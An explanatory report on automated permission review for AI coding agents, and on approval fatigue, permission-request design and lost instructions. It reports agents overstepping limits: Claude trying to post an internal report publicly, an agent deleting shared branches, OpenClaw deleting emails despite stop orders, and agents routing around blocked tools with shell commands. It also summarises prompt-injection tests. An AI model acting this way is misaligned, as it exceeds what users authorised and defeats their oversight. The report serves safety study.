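Claude Code used to ask before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to delete a folder), unless the user had changed the settings. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review as an optional setting called auto mode. It began as a preview on the Team plan, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. In May, Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan, a subscription for individuals. In early June, an update let customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services opt in (Anthropic, 2026), and auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

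On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already set a different default would keep it, though Anthropic would ask some of them once whether to switch. Enterprise customers and developers using Claude through the API or a cloud service still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change. On 22 October the company said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the same plans, extending the change well beyond programmers.

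According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code now start interactive sessions in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version current on 12 November, lists non-interactive runs, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit, and the configuration for US health data as exceptions that still start in manual mode. An Anthropic change log (2026) shows that from 4 November the company's setup guide for managed agents gave new agents automated review by default.

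The October rollout to the other Claude apps is harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for those apps run to 6 November and don't mention it. But the change log refers to auto mode in cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, so the setting had reached at least that product by the end of October.

### How automated review works

In auto mode, a model reviews only riskier actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because these actions either change nothing or leave a record that the user can inspect later. The reviewing model looks for destruction, data leaving the user's own systems, and anything the user hasn't authorised. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanation, which could lead it to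 a bad decision.

If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. Claude had picked a terrible way to finish the job, but nobody had attacked the system.

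### What users did with permission requests

In March Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad actions, and some of the users most likely to refuse may have moved to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't break down the change by cause.

Users' responses to plans are a better clue. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual requests. So users do push back on some of what the agent shows them. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with. They may reject one because they prefer a different method, which is unlikely to happen with a request to list the files in a folder. Part of the gap would exist even if people read every request carefully.

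Users' settings show more directly how much they wanted to avoid approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point, 62% had either used the mode that skips all checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so switching those sessions to auto mode adds a check.

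In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study from outside the company, 64% of the 203 developers also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code didn't seem much more careful about approving its actions. Of that group, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

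Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A warning campaign therefore looks like a poor remedy, though hearing about incidents doesn't necessarily make people careless. The answers are self-reports from people who chose to take part. The survey ran in August and September, just as the default was changing, so some respondents may have counted actions that auto mode approved for them.

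### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February before auto mode existed, offers a more favourable reading. It argues that experienced users stop approving individual actions because they have started monitoring the agent instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

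The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention, but part of the rise probably comes from turning approval off. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one. Once approval is off, interrupting is the only way to object, so the same number of objections produces more interruptions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

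People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They also interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage is not among the common reasons listed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Most of this monitoring is useful for keeping the work on course rather than for preventing damage.

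The survey found no sign of the trade that Anthropic describes. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, but were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Monitoring also requires someone to be present. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. He could review the code in the morning, but he was presumably not monitoring the agent overnight.

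Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it may still be right. A rule covering only irreversible actions would avoid much of the friction. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, a model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, so such a rule would require approval for about one action in 125. About half the actions were software engineering, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that mainly sends email.

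### People and the reviewer on the same commands

To measure catch rates, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

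| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, and automated review had one of 89.0%. (Anthropic gives the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells follow by subtraction.)

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, the catch rate would have been 89.6%. Testers helped least where the reviewer failed, refusing only 5.2% of the commands it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

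People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than a high approval rate, because the right answer here was always to refuse. The decline could be exaggerated if the dangerous request arrived at a set time rather than after a random number of requests. People who clicked through quickly would then have seen more requests by that time and would make up more of the late group. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the request would appear.

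Fatigue can't be the main problem, though. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so asking rarely enough to keep their attention from dropping would raise the catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Perhaps they were already used to clicking "approve" in their own work, didn't understand the commands, or wanted to finish.

The 13.6% figure also depends on the test conditions. These testers had no project of their own to protect, so they were probably less careful than someone whose own database was at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a working developer may answer hundreds of requests a day, so the testers could also have been more careful than developers usually are. Yan's participants caught far more under per-action approval, but over a third of their requests were overreach, and the requests described ordinary purchases and messages.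 Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many harmless ones, which is much harder and closer to real use.

The reviewer's 89% is also hard to interpret. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer or the testers refused in this study. It doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used either. If the 1,053 testers shared a few dozen, the 89% is based on only those commands and is less certain than the number of testers suggests.

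### Overreach that looks reasonable

An agent's real mistakes tend to be less obvious than a planted command. In March Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions, and auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. In one example of the overreach it was meant to stop, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

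In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Agreement was hard to judge because the user had often asked for something similar. It was probably easier to judge for the testers' planted commands, which were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's work.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 11% miss rate in the August study falls within that range, so the two figures don't show that the reviewer had improved.

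They also can't show that the reviewer beats people on such cases. The 52 cases were in the sample because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. In the refused cases, a person had already caught the mistake. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

In the same test, reducing false alarms meant missing more overreach. The reviewer makes a quick first check, then looks more closely at anything that check flags. The quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreach and blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions tested (8.5%). The closer look cut the needless blocks to 40 (0.4%) but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses so that users would rarely see a needless block. That choice is understandable, because an overnight agent that keeps stopping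 for no reason isn't much use, but a bank might accept more needless blocks to catch more overreach.

### Harm in real sessions

For the comparison closest to what users care about, Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how serious any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

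Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison also depends on how often each mode's sessions are flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making manual approval slightly safer. The ranking reverses whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The flagging rates would show which mode is safer, but Anthropic hasn't published them with the comparison.

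Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. The company advised careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, so an engineer who followed that advice would use manual approval for work where a mistake could damage a live database. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people were as good as the automated reviewer at preventing it. The agents may also have differed, because auto mode ran only on certain recent models, while people could use manual approval with others.

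In auto mode's favour, its sessions probably ran longer, which gave the agent more chances to do damage in each one. A fair test would still assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions. A company changing the default for many people could do this by switching a randomly chosen half of them a few weeks after the rest.

The productivity figure has a similar weakness. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and merge into a project. "Ship" could mean submitted or merged, and the announcement doesn't say whether the comparison is with other people or with the same people before they switched. Developers who run several agents at once have the most reason to adopt auto mode, and they would produce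 more pull requests anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

### Outside tests

Anthropic arranged two tests with other organisations. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the retest used attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the reviewer to known attacks. Because the attacks were deliberately malicious, the company warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

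Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could trick it into harming its user. None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded. The automated reviewer had little to prevent, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly every attack themselves. Without a reviewer, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against them.

The effect of adding a reviewer is easier to see in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, which has a similar setting called Auto-review. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Auto-review lowered that to 5.83%, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

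Neither test measures how often agents overreach when nobody is attacking them. playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on a study that does, *Overeager Coding Agents*, which ran four programming agents about 7,500 times. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. In a paired comparison, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when its instructions lacked a sentence about getting the user's consent, and in none when they included it.

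So telling an agent to ask may help even before a person or reviewer sees a request, because the agent attempts less. But the four products differ in many other ways, and an agent may ignore the instruction, as in Yan's example of the deleted email. The study also did not measure how well auto mode catches the overreach that remains.

### Other products, and what they still ask about

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and the only one that no product had adopted. The point about adoption was already out of date, because Claude Code's preview had begun in March. Other developers have since followed.

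GitHub made a version of automated review generally available in its programming assistant, Copilot, on 26 October. Users have to switch it on unless their employer makes it the default. According to Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, a model approves clearly safe actions, and the rest wait for a person. In Claude Code, a risky action is usually blocked instead, and the agent tries something else. Copilot's design resembles the one Yan tested, in which people approved much of the overreach that the reviewer had passed to them. But Copilot users see fewer requests, and those they see are more likely to matter, which may help them pay attention.

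Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers rely on. The 13.6% catch rate casts doubt on this advice. If the tester study's figure carried over, someone who switches to manual mode would have to catch more than 89% of dangerous commands to be safer, because they give up the automated reviewer. The advice makes sense only for someone carefully reviewing one important change, which the study didn't test.

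Having both checks would be better, and the earlier calculation shows when adding human review is worth its cost. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and automated review catches 89% of those. A careful person spends a minute on each command, at a cost of $0.50, and catches half of what the automated review misses. If L is the loss from a dangerous command, the person's review prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.055 × L per command, which exceeds $0.50 only if L is more than about $9,100. Human review is therefore worth its cost when a customer database is at risk, but not when only a scratch file is. Claude Code allows roughly this combination, because users can write a rule that makes it ask before using particular tools even in auto mode.

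The customers in Vorwerck's article keep human review for similar kinds of actions. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action himself when Claude is working on production systems. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reads every comment Claude writes on a colleague's pull request before it is posted. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers, so their examples don't show how common such habits are.

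The company drew a similar line in Claude Duet, an agent that works through people's connected accounts while they are away, released as a preview the day before the October announcement. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet asks before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message, and shows the user the content and the recipients. A separate automated system checks whether each action matches what the user wanted. Payments need approval every time, and Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves.

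## What a permission request needs to show

Most permission requests show less than Claude Duet's do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, usually for one command or call at a time. By default, Claude Code showed the raw command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't. Manus, a general-purpose agent, gave almost no context when it asked for approval.

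Someone who clicks "Allow" gives informed consent only if they know what the action will do and whether it fits what they asked for. A command may not show either, as with the "python3 setup.py" request mentioned earlier. Uninformative requests like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Clearer descriptions of each action would help with that problem. They wouldn't solve a second one, in which every action looks acceptable but the user would refuse the combined result.

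### Acceptable steps, unacceptable outcome

Suppose the traveller tells the agent to email the Lisbon itinerary to three colleagues, but not to share their passport number with anyone. The agent makes three requests:

1. "Read the airline's confirmation email?" The agent needs the flight times, so the traveller allows it.
2. "Save the confirmation as trip.pdf?" A file on the traveller's own computer does no harm, so they allow this too.
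3. "Send trip.pdf to Ana, Ben and Chloe?" These are the right people, and the traveller wants them to have the itinerary.

The confirmation includes the passport number, so the third click sends it to three colleagues. The traveller read every request and gave sensible answers. Asking more often wouldn't have helped, because the agent already asked about every step. The traveller needed to see how the attachment, the email it came from and their original instruction were connected. They could have read the PDF, but the request gave them no reason to.

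In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

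### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed an interface for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. The interface doesn't call the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

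To test it, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details. The third added the user's restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the consequence interface, contained the same facts as the log but connected them.

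| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Correct decisions | Median time | Workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

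Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing people the facts. Connecting the facts may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence interface than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about 5 seconds faster, though the interval barely excludes zero. Workload was about the same with both interfaces and much higher than with the short description. Only 20 people used each interface, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers assigned them at random, so one unusually careful group could have shifted the results.

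The figures for correct decisions depend on half the requests being unsafe. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, they would stop four or five of the unsafe requests with short descriptions and wrongly refuse about 83 safe ones. With the consequence interface, they would stop seven or eight but wrongly refuse about 140. Short descriptions would then produce more correct decisions overall (91% against 86%).

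At the median times in the table, detailed requests would add about 90 minutes of reviewing and 19 mistaken refusals for each additional unsafe request that reviewers stopped. That may be worthwhile when the action could leak a company's invoices, but not when it could mix up a lunch booking. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because people who rarely see unsafe requests may stop looking for them. So detailed requests probably make sense only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

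The consequence interface also failed on some of the cases it was designed for. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a connection.

In the experiment, the statements about consequences were correct. A real product would need software to produce them, and the researchers' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor missed a violation, the request would look safe, and a user who relied on the statement might check less than before.

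The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 240 simulated runs under attack, two agents built on small open models carried out unsafe actions 110 times without the monitor and 13 times with it. In 240 harmless runs, they succeeded 8 fewer times with the monitor. If software can recognise a violation this reliably, there is little reason to ask the user about it. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking people mainly about cases where the monitor's evidence is incomplete.

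### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* examines how people handle permission requests at work. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then wrote a survey based on themes from the interviews. The survey drew 115 usable responses, and 107 of those respondents went on to the questions about permission. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages describe this sample and not practitioners in general.

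These practitioners relied on rules of thumb about risk, scope, fit with the task and the environment the agent was running in. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action that only read data, and 82.2% were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment. About two-thirds were less willing if the request didn't match the task. These rules are sensible, but someone following them would have let the passport number through, because the first step only read an email and the last was what the traveller had asked for.

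Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. Yet 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so some of them must count skimming or approving by default as close attention.

The interviews suggest why repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. One in three survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. If software recorded only their clicks, these people would appear to have consistently wanted the agent to go ahead.

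*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises designers to consider automatically allowing any type of action that users always approve. The practitioner study warns against treating approvals this way. It can't show how much approval comes from fatigue, and trust clearly matters too, since 57% said they were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. But an approval looks the same whether it comes from trust, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool should ask users directly whether they want it to stop requesting permission.

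### Can the user undo it?

The practitioner study proposes that each request show whether the user can reverse the action, and how. Irreversible actions would carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. The proposal is based on interviews in which practitioners said they considered whether they could recover from a mistake. One relied on backups and version history in case the agent deleted something. The study didn't test whether showing this information improves decisions.

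The label would help users estimate the loss if the action is wrong (L in the earlier calculation), so they could save their attention for requests where that loss is large. But a wrong label could be worse than none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists sending an email among the recoverable actions that an agent may take first and report afterwards, but the traveller can't retrieve a passport number from three inboxes. A label such as "free cancellation until 6 p.m. on Friday" would be safer than "reversible", because the user can check it and knows the deadline for undoing the action.

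### Command, outcome or whole plan

Approving a command gives the user control over an exact step, but the command may not make its effect clear. Approving a plan covers many steps with one decision, and users do reject plans (39% of them in Claude Code). But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details. For example, a user could reasonably approve "Email the itinerary to three colleagues" without knowing which file the agent will attach.

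The evidence for plan approval is thin. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned work with agents, watched the agents and reviewed their work afterwards. This shows that planning together is practical, but it doesn't show that it prevents mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

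An experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives some support to asking people to approve outcomes. It varied only what people saw, not when they approved, so it doesn't show whether approving an outcome works better than approving a plan. A product can also ask for both, as the programming agent Devin does when it asks users to approve its plan and later the finished code changes. The Lisbon agent could ask the traveller to approve the plan once, then show the consequences of the payment and the email before each goes ahead.

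Improving what people are asked to approve may not make them much better at responding to problems. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The oversight method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

### More information can make oversight harder

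In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the log and the user's restriction reduced unsafe approvals but made the work much more demanding. Outside an experiment, people can respond by not reading. In the practitioner survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. More than half still wanted a lasting log, which is useful for finding out what went wrong later even if nobody wants to read it before every approval.

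Extra information can also make people more confident without making them right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display listed a task's requirements and put a green tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. The tick appeared even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, which may be one reason people grew more confident in wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues avoided that problem by using an independent record and giving no verdict. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs an agent, similarly recommends that the request show the software's own warning before the agent's explanation. Neither approach helps if the independent record is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether people notice mistaken summaries.

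A visible sign of trouble seems to help people more than a general reminder to be careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. Participants often missed defects that caused no visible failure and stayed confident in the result, but they readily spotted faulty work when a check visibly failed. For the itinerary, highlighting the passport number in the attachment would probably work better than adding a paragraph about everything the agent had read.

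### What "allow" and "deny" mean

Evidence on how to word the options comes from product reviews and interviews, not from experiments comparing different wordings. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed the Claude chatbot in May and June 2026, when its settings were "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. The paper also found that Claude Cowork users couldn't use the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. An "allow" button should make clear how long the permission lasts and how to end it.

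"Deny" is ambiguous too. One interviewee in the practitioner study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals. The study proposes separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach, so the traveller could choose between "don't send this file" and "don't send my passport number in any form".

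Some designs let users change the action as well. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, supports approving, editing or rejecting a request. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, participants could replace the agent's proposed action with their own. Editing would best suit the traveller, who wants to send the itinerary without the page that shows the passport number.

An answer also has to apply to the request the user saw. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes software that stores only one "current request", so a click meant for one request can approve the next. Giving every request its own identifier prevents this. The guide also suggests that notifications on a locked phone should only let people deny requests, so that a careless tap can't approve a risky action.

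### When nobody answers

Only proposals exist for handling unanswered requests. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification for agents, recommends treating silence as a refusal after a set time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that this keeps the task moving but answers on the user's behalf. Waiting indefinitely avoids that but can stall the task, and sending a single reminder is a compromise. If the user stops the agent while a request is still open, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that the software tell the model that nobody refused. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a booking the traveller wanted or try to work around the supposed refusal.

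*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that an agent save the exact action it wants approved and do other tasks until the answer arrives. For example, it could compare hotels while it waits for permission to pay for a flight. If the fare has risen by the time the traveller approves the payment, the agent should ask again, because they approved a different price.

Treating silence as a refusal isn't always safe either. Suppose the agent asks at 11 p.m. whether to cancel a hotel booking that the traveller no longer needs, and free cancellation ends at midnight. If the traveller is asleep, they end up paying for the room. For actions with a deadline, the agent could ask earlier in the day what it should do if it gets no answer.

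## Undoing an agent's mistakes: damaged files and a deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting messages anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent never asked for permission, so a clearer permission request wouldn't have helped. She needed software that blocked the deletions or, failing that, a quick way to stop the agent and restore her email.

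### How the agent lost its instruction

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot of the conversation, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it deleted hundreds of emails before she reached the computer and shut down its processes.

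Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The same workflow had run safely for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction.

That is probably right, but nobody has confirmed it. News reports, including one from Krebs on Security (2026), draw on Yue's posts and screenshots. She had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's settings, and said she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after "Do not do that", which she sent during the deletions. Perhaps the software held her messages back until the agent finished its current task.

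Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email after compaction in 30 of them.

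The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). Losing the instruction made deletion much more likely, but the agent sometimes deleted email even when the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

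Larger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets part of the goal can often work it out again from the files it has already written, but a rule such as "don't delete anything yet" usually exists only in the conversation.

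Software can store such rules separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this, and it kept over 90% of the rules, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested. Models then complied with the rules on 93% to 96% of test questions. That's a big improvement, but a failure rate of 4% to 7% is still too high for an action that destroys something.

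### A gate that doesn't depend on the agent's memory

OpenClaw's reply to Yue's complaint included an apology and a statement that it had saved a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. But this rule was another instruction, which the model could fail to read, apply to the case at hand or follow.

A gate is software outside the model that stops an action until some condition is met. One example is the program Yan built to apply standing rules, which sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to use a tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that kind of action, then allows the call, asks the user or blocks it. If there is no rule, it asks. If Yue's agent had run behind a gate with deletion set to "ask", the first deletion would have waited for her answer even if the agent had completely lost her instruction.

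The gate has to cover every way of taking the action, though. If it covers only the email app's delete button, an agent that can also delete messages by typing a command may do that instead. This doesn't require malice, since an agent trying to finish a job will often try another method when one fails.

A gate also can't make anyone's answer wise, as Yan's experiment showed.

### 290 reports of damaged files

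*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a broader view of how such protections fail, drawing on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to people's files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report faults in software, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

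They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. They could assign several causes to one report.

| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| A safeguard failed, for example because the agent found a way around it | 147 |
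| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| Fixed permissions were too loose, or so strict that people bypassed them | 130 |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 |
| The approval request was uninformative | 31 |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |

Some of the wrong actions were small mistakes that did serious damage. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" also stands for that folder. Among the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, 38 involved an instruction that the model ignored and 28 involved one that compaction had removed, as in Yue's account.

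In 77 reports, the agent used shell commands to get around a safeguard. For example, if it was blocked from opening a file with the built-in reader, it could print the file's contents with a command instead. Many products try to prevent this by blocking dangerous commands, but there are so many ways to delete a file that a list of forbidden commands is bound to miss some.

User review played a part in 105 reports, six of which involved both automatic approval and an uninformative request. In most of the 80 cases of automatic approval, the user had turned review off, so the total doesn't mean that review failed in 105 of 290 attempts.

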